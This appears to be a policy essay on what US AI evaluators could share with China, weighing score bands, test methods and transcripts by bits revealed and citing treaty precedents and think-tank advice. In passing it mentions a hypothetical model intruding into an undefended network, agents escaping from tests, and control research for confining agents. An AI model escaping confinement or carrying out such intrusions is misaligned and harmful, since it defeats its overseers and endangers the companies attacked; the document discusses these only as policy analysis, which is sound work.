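The team software is the main reason for the high rating on methods. It raised the model's score from 40% to 70%, and a Chinese developer could try it on its own models the same day. The statement and the score show only that such a break-in is possible, which would hardly surprise Chinese developers, since two American models had already beaten an undefended network in every completed run. If nobody had expected the ability, the same one-line statement could redirect a research programme and would deserve a high rating. The test method's rating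 stays low as long as Washington describes the network without handing it over, because a developer with a working copy could train on it.

The transcripts are also dangerous because a Chinese intelligence service could use the firewall flaw against any company with that firewall. The six failed runs are useful too, because they show which defences stopped the model. If Washington waited to share the transcripts until the manufacturer had fixed the flaw and customers had installed the fix, the rating for weaknesses would fall to medium or low. But the rating would stay high for years if CAISI had modelled the network on a real power company's.

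Each item's rating depends on what else is shared. Once Beijing has enough of the test method to build a similar network, it can test the released model itself, at least as far as the safeguards allow, so the July score band becomes almost worthless to it. The March score becomes more valuable, because Beijing can run its own best model on that network and see how far behind it is. An official who shares the test method could therefore safely add the score band, but should think hard before adding the March score.

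### Waiting hides more than rounding

Rounding the score hides little here, because twenty attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 14 times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, which is already a wider range than a reported band of 50% to 75%.

As in the earlier example with time horizons, suppose that Beijing's estimate of the developer's lead and CAISI's test each have a standard error of two months. If the test's error comes entirely from the small number of attempts, replacing the score with the band raises it to about 2.4 months. Beijing's uncertainty about the lead then falls by these amounts, in bits:

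| When Beijing receives the result | Exact score | Score band |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| After a system card with an equally good measurement | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| After Beijing has also tested the model itself | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Rounding the score before release removes about a quarter of what Beijing would learn. Waiting for the system card removes about 40% without any rounding, and waiting until Beijing has tested the model removes nearly 80%. (Rounding would hide much more if CAISI had run the test 500 times, because the exact score would then be precise.)

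However, a warning that arrives after the release comes too late for anyone to prepare. If Washington wants Chinese banks and hospitals to have their defences ready before criminals can buy the model, only the offers made in March would help, and the threshold statement would work as well as the exact score. The July band is enough if the goal is to give both governments a common scale for comparing models.

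Washington could also make the March statement vaguer by reporting once a quarter whether any American model it had tested had crossed the threshold, without naming the developer. Beijing would still get most of the warning. If five developers were equally likely, it would lack 2.3 bits of information about whose model it was, and it would know the test date only to within three months.

### Two precedents for sharing less than everything

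The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. As Bucknall and colleagues describe it, the members agreed in advance how much detail the planes could record, and an observing country may use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The observed country may inspect the plane before the flight or supply its own plane for the observing country to use.

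Two governments could agree on fixed rules for which tests to report, how wide the score bands should be and how long after a model's release to share the results. If they decided case by case, a rival could learn something from the choice itself. For example, if Washington usually sent exact scores but once sent a band, Beijing would wonder why.

Sharing test scores requires more trust than the Open Skies treaty does. Under the treaty, the observing country takes its own pictures, while a government that receives a test score has to rely on the other side's word. The treaty has also proved fragile, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

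Anthropic's method of proving what it knew about software flaws could help a little. In March CAISI could give Beijing a hash of the result, a short code that nobody can work backward from, and in July the result itself. Beijing could then check that nobody had changed the score in between to match the system card. With 20 attempts there are only 21 possible scores, so Beijing could hash each one and look for a match unless CAISI added a long random string to the result before hashing it. CAISI would also need to send a hash every month, whether or not it had a new result, to avoid revealing when it had tested something.

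A hash can't prove that CAISI ran the test honestly. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on "verifiable audits", methods that would let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. If such methods worked, Washington could prove that a score was accurate without handing over the transcripts.

The other precedent concerns permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

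RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact, and that a lack of contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also worried that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it might keep them at a higher state of readiness, which could increase the overall danger.

The closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard rather than a test score, and the US government has already helped to spread one without revealing the secret tests behind it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. The tests assess whether a model could help someone obtain nuclear or radiological weapons. The agency and the company also developed classifiers, programs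 that detect dangerous nuclear content, and other developers are getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for technical talks with China, because neither country wants such weapons to spread. That seems right for safeguards against these risks, but not for the secret test questions.

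### What the published advice recommends

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on sharing test results. It sorts information into three tiers, based on whether the information includes a company's sensitive research and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security.

| Tier | What it includes |
|---|---|
| "No brainers", to share by default | Standards for testing and risk management, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
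| "Gray area", to decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results of tests before release if shared afterwards, results of tests after release, forecasts of capabilities |
| "High trust", not to share by default | Results of tests before release if shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The July score band falls in the grey area. The exact March score and the March threshold statement both fall in the high-trust tier, even though the statement reveals less than the score. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are broad and that later work should divide them more finely.

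Thurnherr's tiers are for an international network of AI safety institutes, which did not include China. When partners share a document, the danger is that one of them leaks it. If the chance of a leak is one in ten, giving the document directly to Beijing makes the same harm ten times as likely. So some of the grey area belongs in the top tier when the recipient is a rival, above all the techniques that bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

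Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical cooperation between rivals by asking whether working together would advance the world's best models, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They found verification and protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms claims that both sides already know about, and protocols record existing good practice. Evaluations can expose national-security information and the best elicitation techniques.

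Even the easier areas carry some risk. An inspector who checks the chips in a data centre may also see its security systems, and a country that helps to design a verification tool could hide a back door in it. Bucknall and colleagues still suggest joint work on evaluations of less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. CAISI's network-intrusion result is much more sensitive than results on those subjects would be.

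RAND would avoid technical subjects where possible and instead discuss how each country manages risk, where to draw red lines and how to run a safety institute. It also thinks the United States could learn from China here, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

RAND's main argument for caution is that even a few months' lead could matter. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October. If CAISI's team software saved Chinese developers one month of work, it would shorten that lead by about a sixth. The July score band would save them no work. RAND's argument is therefore strong against sharing the settings but weak against sharing old scores.

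In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander are more willing to have the two governments discuss technical matters. They want experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange testing protocols, methods of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and ways of reducing risk. The experts would start with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not discuss Chinese access to American models, and neither side would have to give something up in return for what it received.

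Defining "testing protocols" precisely resolves much of the disagreement with RAND. A rule that testers should switch off a model's safeguards and report the number of attempts helps both countries test properly without giving either a better hacking agent. RAND's worry applies to the exercises themselves, because a developer can use them for training. Red teaming is harder to divide this way, because a useful description of how to get past a model's safeguards is also a set of instructions for doing it.

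Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes a similar middle position and recommends "limited and strategic sharing" of information about emerging threats and about good ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes furthest, proposing that both countries publish their latest research on alignment (making models do what people intend) and control (keeping them contained if they don't). It argues that such techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, and that hiding the best ones makes it more likely that someone else will lose control of a model. It also calls for an official working group to explore a Chinese proposal for joint testing of seriously harmful capabilities.

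The claim about competitive advantage is too confident. RAND points out that research into how models work internally, though done largely for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, and they especially help developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese developers are. Control research looks easier to share, since a better way of confining an agent seldom makes the agent more capable, but better confinement may still make a military more willing to use an agent.

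None of this advice calls for giving a rival test results on unreleased models. The Center for American Progress wants the working group to explore joint testing, which could eventually lead to sharing such results, but it wants Washington to consult its allies first.

### What the sharer gets back

Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argues for dialogue with China mainly on grounds of American self-interest. Chow quotes her as saying that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Chu also asked how Washington could understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities if it shut itself out.

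That last point may hurt the talks, because it gives Chinese officials who read it good reason to send people who know little and say little. But it is a fair description of what each side wants, so one way to judge an exchange is whether American analysts would learn something from the Chinese half that they couldn't learn by testing China's open-weight models themselves.

Even if Beijing agreed to exchange test results on unreleased models, it might currently have few to send. According to Asia Society, China has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which looks like CAISI's natural counterpart, is a network of institutes. It does no testing itself, though several members do. Those members also don't appear to work as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI does with American ones.

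What each side learns also depends on who attends the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander write that at the last official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society, however, describes the American team as generalists from diplomatic and White House channels. On either account, the two delegations could hardly have compared test results in depth.

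Sharing could also benefit the United States by making a rival's AI safer, even if China shares nothing in return. If a Chinese developer fixes a fault that would have let its agents escape from a test, Americans are safer too. The Center for American Progress therefore thinks that publishing alignment and control research could be worthwhile even if only the United States did it. Chinese developers might build the results into open-weight models that people all over the world use.

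That argument applies much better to safety research and warnings than to scores. In the hypothetical case, the threshold statement could make the United States safer by prompting Chinese companies to close gaps that criminals would otherwise use. The July score band wouldn't lead anyone to fix anything. Washington would benefit mostly from what Beijing sends back and from the habit of exchanging information, so it makes sense to ask for something in return. MacCarthy and Schonander's rule against bargaining is therefore better suited to sharing methods than to sharing results.

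Sharing can also help when a rival is dangerously wrong about what a model can do. In his November speech, Bessent said one aim of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. If Chinese officials wrongly believed that a model could disable their country's power grid, an honest score might reassure them, provided they trusted it.

Making a rival's technology safer can also make the rival more formidable, as American officials feared with Pakistan. RAND worries that more reliable AI would encourage China to use it in more military systems, where it might still fail and set off a crisis. That is a reason to look at what a safeguard does before sharing it. An army would gain a lot from a method that makes AI agents follow complicated orders reliably, but little from a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining nerve agents.

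### Common errors

How much a score band reveals depends on what Beijing already knows. The July band for the hypothetical model would give Beijing 0.37 bits if it knew only what it had known in March, but 0.08 bits, about a fifth as much, once it has read the system card and tested the model. Officials can overestimate what an offer reveals by comparing it with total secrecy, since CAISI's file on the model may well be classified and the band therefore looks like a disclosure of classified information. They can also underestimate it by counting on a public record that may never appear. If the developer kept the model for its own use and published nothing, a July score would reveal nearly as much as a March one.

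Revealing combinations of disclosures are easy to miss when different offices do the sharing. The Treasury leads the American side of the dialogue, CAISI tests models and the NSA decides the classified threshold. Suppose the Treasury makes the March threshold statement and CAISI later sends the July score band. Each disclosure is fairly harmless alone, but together they reveal that the developer had the model at least three months before releasing it in June. To catch such combinations, somebody in Washington has to keep one list of everything the government has told Beijing and check each new offer against it.

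Asia Society suggests that a rival could also combine shared test information with what it knows about hacking. It attributes the secrecy of the American cyber benchmark to a concern that published thresholds could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive operations. An official who thinks only about AI would miss that a threshold set at a particular kind of attack may show which attacks American agencies consider hard, or which ones they can't yet stop.

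Bits are a poor measure of harm on their own. The transcripts in the hypothetical case list how many tokens each run used. If each count could be anything from one million to 50 million, to the nearest million, 20 counts could carry up to 113 bits, but Beijing would probably do nothing differently after reading them. The name of the firewall, if it is one of 50 equally likely brands, carries fewer than six bits but could let Beijing break into thousands of companies. An assessment should therefore name the decision that a finding might change, because the number of bits hardly matters if nobody can think of one.

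The last error is to treat test results as the government's property. Asia Society stresses that all of CAISI's arrangements with the leading developers are voluntary. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information if an institute shares too much of what they provide, and that the institute may not know what to ask for. A developer has little reason to offer a model in March if commercial rivals or Beijing might learn its score before customers do.

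The risk that a developer withdraws early access to its models can outweigh everything else. Suppose one developer's early access is worth 100 points a year to Washington, and sending Beijing the exact March score would gain Washington 5 points. Sharing the score is then a mistake if it raises the chance that the developer withdraws for a year by more than five percentage points, even if Beijing learns nothing of value. Sharing the July score band is much less likely to offend a company that has already published a similar figure.

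Thurnherr notes that a law requiring developers to submit their models would reduce this danger. Without such a law, CAISI could specify in its agreements which results it may share, with whom and how long after release.
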